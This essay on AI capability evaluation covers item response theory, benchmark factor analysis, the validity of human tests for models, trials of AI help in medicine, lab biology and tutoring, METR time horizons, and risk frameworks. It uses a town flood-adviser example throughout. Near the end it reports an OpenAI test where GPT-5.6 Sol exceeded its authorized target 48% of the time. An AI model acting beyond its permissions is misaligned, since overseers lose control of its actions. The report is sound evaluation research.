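For a question with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.1, the exponent is zero when a system's ability is 3, so P = 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 55%. At an ability of 4, P = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 84%. At an ability of 2, P is about 26%, and it never falls below 10%, however low the ability.

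Testers have to work backwards, from answers to ability. Suppose a system gets this question right and fails a second one that has a difficulty of 5 and is otherwise the same. For each possible ability, the tester multiplies the chance of the success by the chance of the failure:

| Ability | First question right | Second question wrong | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 89% | 24% |
| 3 | 55% | 86% | 47% |
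| 4 | 84% | 74% | 62% |
| 5 | 96% | 45% | 43% |

Of these four ability levels, 4 fits the answers best. With hundreds of questions, the estimate is much more precise. The method also lets testers compare systems that answered different questions, if enough questions overlap to put all the difficulties on one scale. And it can expose bad questions. If weak systems answer a question correctly more often than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong.

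Item response theory estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of the systems that took the test, so the difficulties describe what was hard for those systems. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rating what each question demands. Item response theory also can't measure ability on a saturated test, because when a system gets every question right, a higher ability estimate always fits its answers better.

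*GIM* (2026) used this approach to estimate recent models' abilities in seven categories of question. The profiles were surprisingly flat. Models with high overall ability did well in nearly every category, and GPT-5.4 Pro's profile was especially even. But each question draws on several abilities and counts towards only one category, which would flatten the profiles. Nearly every model also did unusually well at following constraints, perhaps because the harder questions about constraints also involved mathematics or logic and were counted in those categories instead.

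### Whether the abilities are separate

If one underlying ability determined every score, a profile would contain no more information than a total. Factor analysis, the method behind the CHC theory of human abilities, can test whether one does, using the scores of many models. A benchmark's "loading" is its correlation with an underlying factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

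*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark's loading on that factor was above 0.76, which implies that even the two least related benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.58.

Other analyses found more than one factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation and another that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) used a much wider set of 44 tasks and 60 models and found several distinct skills, which remained stable when the researchers removed some tasks or models. The number of factors therefore depends heavily on how varied the tasks are.

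A strong general factor doesn't prove that the abilities are the same. Among primary school children, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Model size plays a similar role for language models, since developers tend to improve many abilities at once when they build a larger model. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gave models tasks from human psychology, the main dimension correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of model size.

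Thinking and acting are harder to separate statistically. *APTBench* (2025) compared models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems with their scores on agent tasks, such as working in a computer terminal. The general scores did not predict the agent scores well. A few models did well on all the agent tasks, which might point to a separate "agentic ability".

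There is a simpler explanation for part of this. Many of the models had similar, high scores on the general tests, and a correlation shrinks when one of the scores hardly varies. If r is the correlation among all models, and u is the spread of general scores in the selected group divided by their spread among all models, then the correlation in the group is

r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

assuming a straight-line relation with even scatter. With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, it falls to 0.38. Two abilities that are closely related among all models can therefore look almost unrelated among the best ones.

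Agent tests also require a lot of thinking, so a factor that they share could reflect planning, memory or skill with tools. Correlations between models can't show which, and experiments that keep the model the same and change one condition give better evidence. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning, which shows that much of its apparent weakness at exploring came from lost information.

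### Whether human tests mean the same for machines

Every number in a profile has a label, such as "working memory" or "reasoning", and the label may be wrong. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. Decades of research have often established this for tests designed for people, which makes those tests attractive for measuring AI systems. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), for example, reports percentiles for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other older models on the WAIS-IV, an intelligence test for adults.

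Aguilera Briones points out that a test validated with people isn't automatically valid for machines. Standardized instructions and scoring make a test repeatable, but they don't show that a question measures the same property in a machine. Measuring the same property requires what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that equal scores indicate equal levels of the ability in every group tested. For instance, repeating a list of digits strains a person's memory, but a model that still has the list in its input only has to copy it.

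Comparing how test scores correlate can reveal such differences. If two tests depend on working memory, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. In *CogBattery*, the correlation between working-memory measures was 0.317 for people but 0.076 for models. The models' scores were highly repeatable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. For another pair of tasks, the correlation was 0.06 for people and 0.44 for models. The same tests seem to draw on different combinations of abilities in the two groups.

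Changing a test's format can reveal what it measures. Raven's Progressive Matrices are visual puzzles that psychologists use to test reasoning. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the leading models of 2025 did worse than most people when shown the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people when given written descriptions of the same puzzles. A low score from a person with good eyesight probably indicates difficulty with reasoning, but these models' low scores mostly indicated difficulty with seeing. Developers relying on a profile that listed the result under "reasoning" would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

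The town can make the same check. If its adviser does badly at finding the rule behind ten past floods shown on maps, the town should describe those floods in words and test the adviser again. The town should then give both versions to the hydrologists, because a written list of street heights that helps the adviser may be much harder for a person to use than a map.

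## What cognitive scores say about effects in the world

The council can't use the flood adviser's profile, however excellent, to predict how many more people will get out of Mill Lane in time. A forecast gets people out only if the duty officer reads it and acts on it, or if the council has connected the system to the alert service and lets it act by itself. Researchers have tested both arrangements, and systems have often achieved less than expected from their scores.

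### Advice that people have to use

When people act on advice, several things have to go right. Suppose the duty officer gives the adviser all the readings it needs 70% of the time, and the adviser is then right 95% of the time. She follows good advice half the time, and the road crews carry out her orders correctly 90% of the time. The town then does the right thing in about 30% of cases (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9). An adviser that was right 99% of the time would raise this to 31%, but if the adviser stayed at 95% and the officer followed good advice 80% of the time, it would rise to 48%.

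Bean, Payne and colleagues measured losses of this kind in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of 1,298 people in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

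Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often as the people who consulted the models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which means it named one in somewhat under half of cases.

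The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. More was lost when people chose among the models' suggestions. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. People then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

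The models were also at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A test that used only one description of each case would have missed this inconsistency.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the results. They scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got more than 80% right while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the people with simulated patients, played by a language model. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, real people did only two to three points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between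 the simulated and real scores.

The study ran in autumn 2024 with models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also role-playing, and people who are really ill might describe their illness more fully. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2026), the senior author, Adam Mahdi, said developers should test their systems with a wide range of real users, much as new medicines are tested in clinical trials.

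### Novices in a laboratory

AI models do well on written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could give untrained people skills they could misuse. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the models help with practical work. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of procedures. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core procedures, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

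People with AI tended to get further. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, although a very large one is unlikely.

The benefit was much clearer in tests on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

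One explanation for the difference is that people can't learn manual skill from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory trial's conversations and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice. In one procedure, participants had to choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 29 used a combination that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so what looked like clumsiness was partly poor choices of materials or method. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

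### When help changes what people do

Good answers from an AI system can make results worse if people do less for themselves. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 2,379 university students, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities. Across all courses, the drop was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and the statistical evidence for it was fairly weak.

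The duty officer might likewise stop checking the gauges once the adviser has been right for a year. To find out whether the adviser helps, the town has to compare officers who have it with officers who don't, including on days when it fails.

### Time horizons

If a system can act on its own, testers also have to measure how well it acts. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task the system can handle. The system is often several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

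METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to rate each task's difficulty. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the capability formula from psychological testing, with the logarithm of h as the system's ability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty.

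Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a work week, and β is 1. An 80% success rate requires (t/h)^β to be 1/4, so the system's 80% horizon is 10 hours. Its 99% horizon would be only about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. But by this calculation, a system with a one-week horizon may still need supervision on a half-hour job.

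Horizons grew so fast in 2026 that METR's tasks became too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks that long, and METR had often estimated how long they would take humans instead of measuring it. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

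In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

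A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean deeper reasoning. To finish a long task, an agent has to find a plan, carry out many steps without a serious mistake, and use tools such as a terminal. Making fewer mistakes per step can lengthen its horizon even if it plans no better, and a harness that preserves its notes might help as much. METR chooses and adjusts the harness for each model, so the horizon measures the whole agent. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Even so, a task that takes a person a week may contain a lot of routine work and only a few hard inferences.

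### Whole projects and real work

METR's original tasks are neater than most paid work because they come with complete instructions and a program can usually check the result. METR found that agents did substantially worse when graders judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. It gives an AI agent the client's brief and files. Evaluators then compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent in the first round, in October 2025, succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. That figure doesn't describe the agents of late 2026.

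The result was striking because, in the same year, the best models were approaching professionals' quality on GDPval. Project length alone can't explain it. Half of the freelance projects took a person more than about 11.5 hours. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so with β at 1, METR's curve gives it a 17% chance of completing an 11.5-hour task. No system in the Index's first round came near that success rate. The projects also required agents to handle unusual file formats, keep many pieces consistent and satisfy a client's taste, and a failure in any of these could ruin an otherwise good project.

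More recent tests still show a gap. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two models that lead its index of general capability. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, had also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. Epoch is only one employer, and a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still save employees time.

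Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by rewarding answers that pass a program's checks, but they have no program that checks whether a research idea is good. Both tasks end in an output, so the models fall short in their thinking as well as in their ability to act.

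*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the gap between tests and work by comparing horizons on METR's scale with horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the METR figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on Epoch's capability index and the companies' tasks differed from METR's. Still, differences in method would have to be very large to explain all of a 33-fold gap.

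### Measuring the link itself

Burnell and colleagues expect each of their ten faculties to matter for some real performance. For example, a system that can't plan should struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding should struggle with complicated human interactions. They say researchers still have to demonstrate these relationships. Until then, a town that sees a system's low attention score can't tell whether the weakness would delay an evacuation by five minutes or result in losing all of Mill Lane.

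Studies from 2026 have measured parts of the link between cognitive scores and real-world effects. Bean and colleagues compared exam scores with people's decisions, and Epoch compared general capability with its own work standard, but neither separated the effects of individual cognitive faculties. To do that, researchers would need to give many systems with different cognitive profiles the same real work and the same permissions, then see which scores predicted the results. This is difficult because most leading models are strong in the same areas. Researchers could instead change one ability at a time, for instance by giving a model better memory and seeing whether its evacuation plans save more time.

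The town could run a smaller version. It could randomly assign duty officers to work with the adviser, a weaker adviser or none, and put all of them through the same simulated flood. If the stronger adviser's forecasts are better but the officers using it do no better, the council should look at how they use the forecasts before it pays for a more accurate model.

### How risk rules use the distinction

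Under the EU's code of practice, developers consider a model's affordances separately from its capabilities and propensities. Affordances include the tools and physical systems the model can reach and how much human oversight it has. Two companies could therefore use the same model and face different risks if one connected it to a power station and the other to a word processor. Permission levels like those of Zheng and colleagues serve a similar purpose inside an organization.

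But the code's "capabilities" include more than cognitive ones such as long-range planning. They also include operating autonomously, using tools and controlling physical systems. A developer who follows the code has to assess these as well, so tests that grade only written answers won't be enough.

Propensities need their own tests because they don't reliably follow ability. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were permitted to do. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time. The more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. A regulator who judged this risk by ability alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, at least on OpenAI's own test.

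Company safety frameworks set thresholds both for what a model can help people do and for what it can do itself. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one threshold for biological and chemical risk was whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and one for cybersecurity was whether a model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In Anthropic's policy of the same year, the first weapons threshold concerned help to people with a basic technical background, and one threshold for AI research was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

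These thresholds require different evidence. To show that a model helps novices, evaluators need to compare novices with and without it, as in the laboratory trial. To show that it can do a researcher's job, they need to give it that job, with a researcher's tools and access. A written test costs less than either and can show which models need the full trial. Evaluators should also choose a trial that suits the decision. Hong and Kleinman's group warn that their results don't estimate the worst case, because later models are better and other users may be more skilled.

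### What an evaluator may infer

An evaluator may infer from a high score that the system can produce outputs of that quality on similar tasks under similar conditions. If the results in use are poor, the evaluator has reason to suspect the harness, the permissions or the way people consult the system, although the real tasks may also differ from the test. A high score doesn't show that people will make better decisions, that an agent will carry out its plans reliably or that the system is safe to connect to anything. A high score on a dangerous subject is a good reason to run a trial and to restrict access in the meantime.

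A low score supports fewer conclusions. If testers have ruled out low effort, bad questions and a poor harness, they can infer that the system, as tested, can't do that kind of thinking well, but not that it will have little effect in the world. A simple sluice gate can drown somebody, and a bad forecast can lead an officer who trusts it to evacuate the wrong street. The system might also do much better with a tool that the testers left out. If the job doesn't need the tested ability, a low score may make no difference to the system's effects.

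Suppose one flood adviser gets 95% of its test forecasts right and another gets 85%. In the simulated flood, officers with the first adviser take 50 minutes to clear Mill Lane, because its reports are long and they miss the warning on page three. Officers with the second take 35 minutes, and officers with no adviser take 45. The first adviser still forecasts better. If enough officers took part to rule out chance, the council should use the second one for now, ask the first supplier for shorter reports, and run the exercise again.
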